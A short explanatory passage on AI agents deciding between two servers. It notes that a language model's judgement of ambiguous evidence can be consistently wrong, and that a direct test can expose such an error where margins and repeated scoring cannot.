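A simple program could make all the decisions in this example except the last, which requires understanding what the administrator wrote. An agent also needs a language model when the evidence is harder to compare, such as when one server is slower but the other's log contains an unfamiliar error message. The model's score may then be wrong in the same way every time, and neither a margin nor repeated scoring will reveal the mistake. A direct test might reveal it, such as sending a request that should trigger the error if the fault is real.
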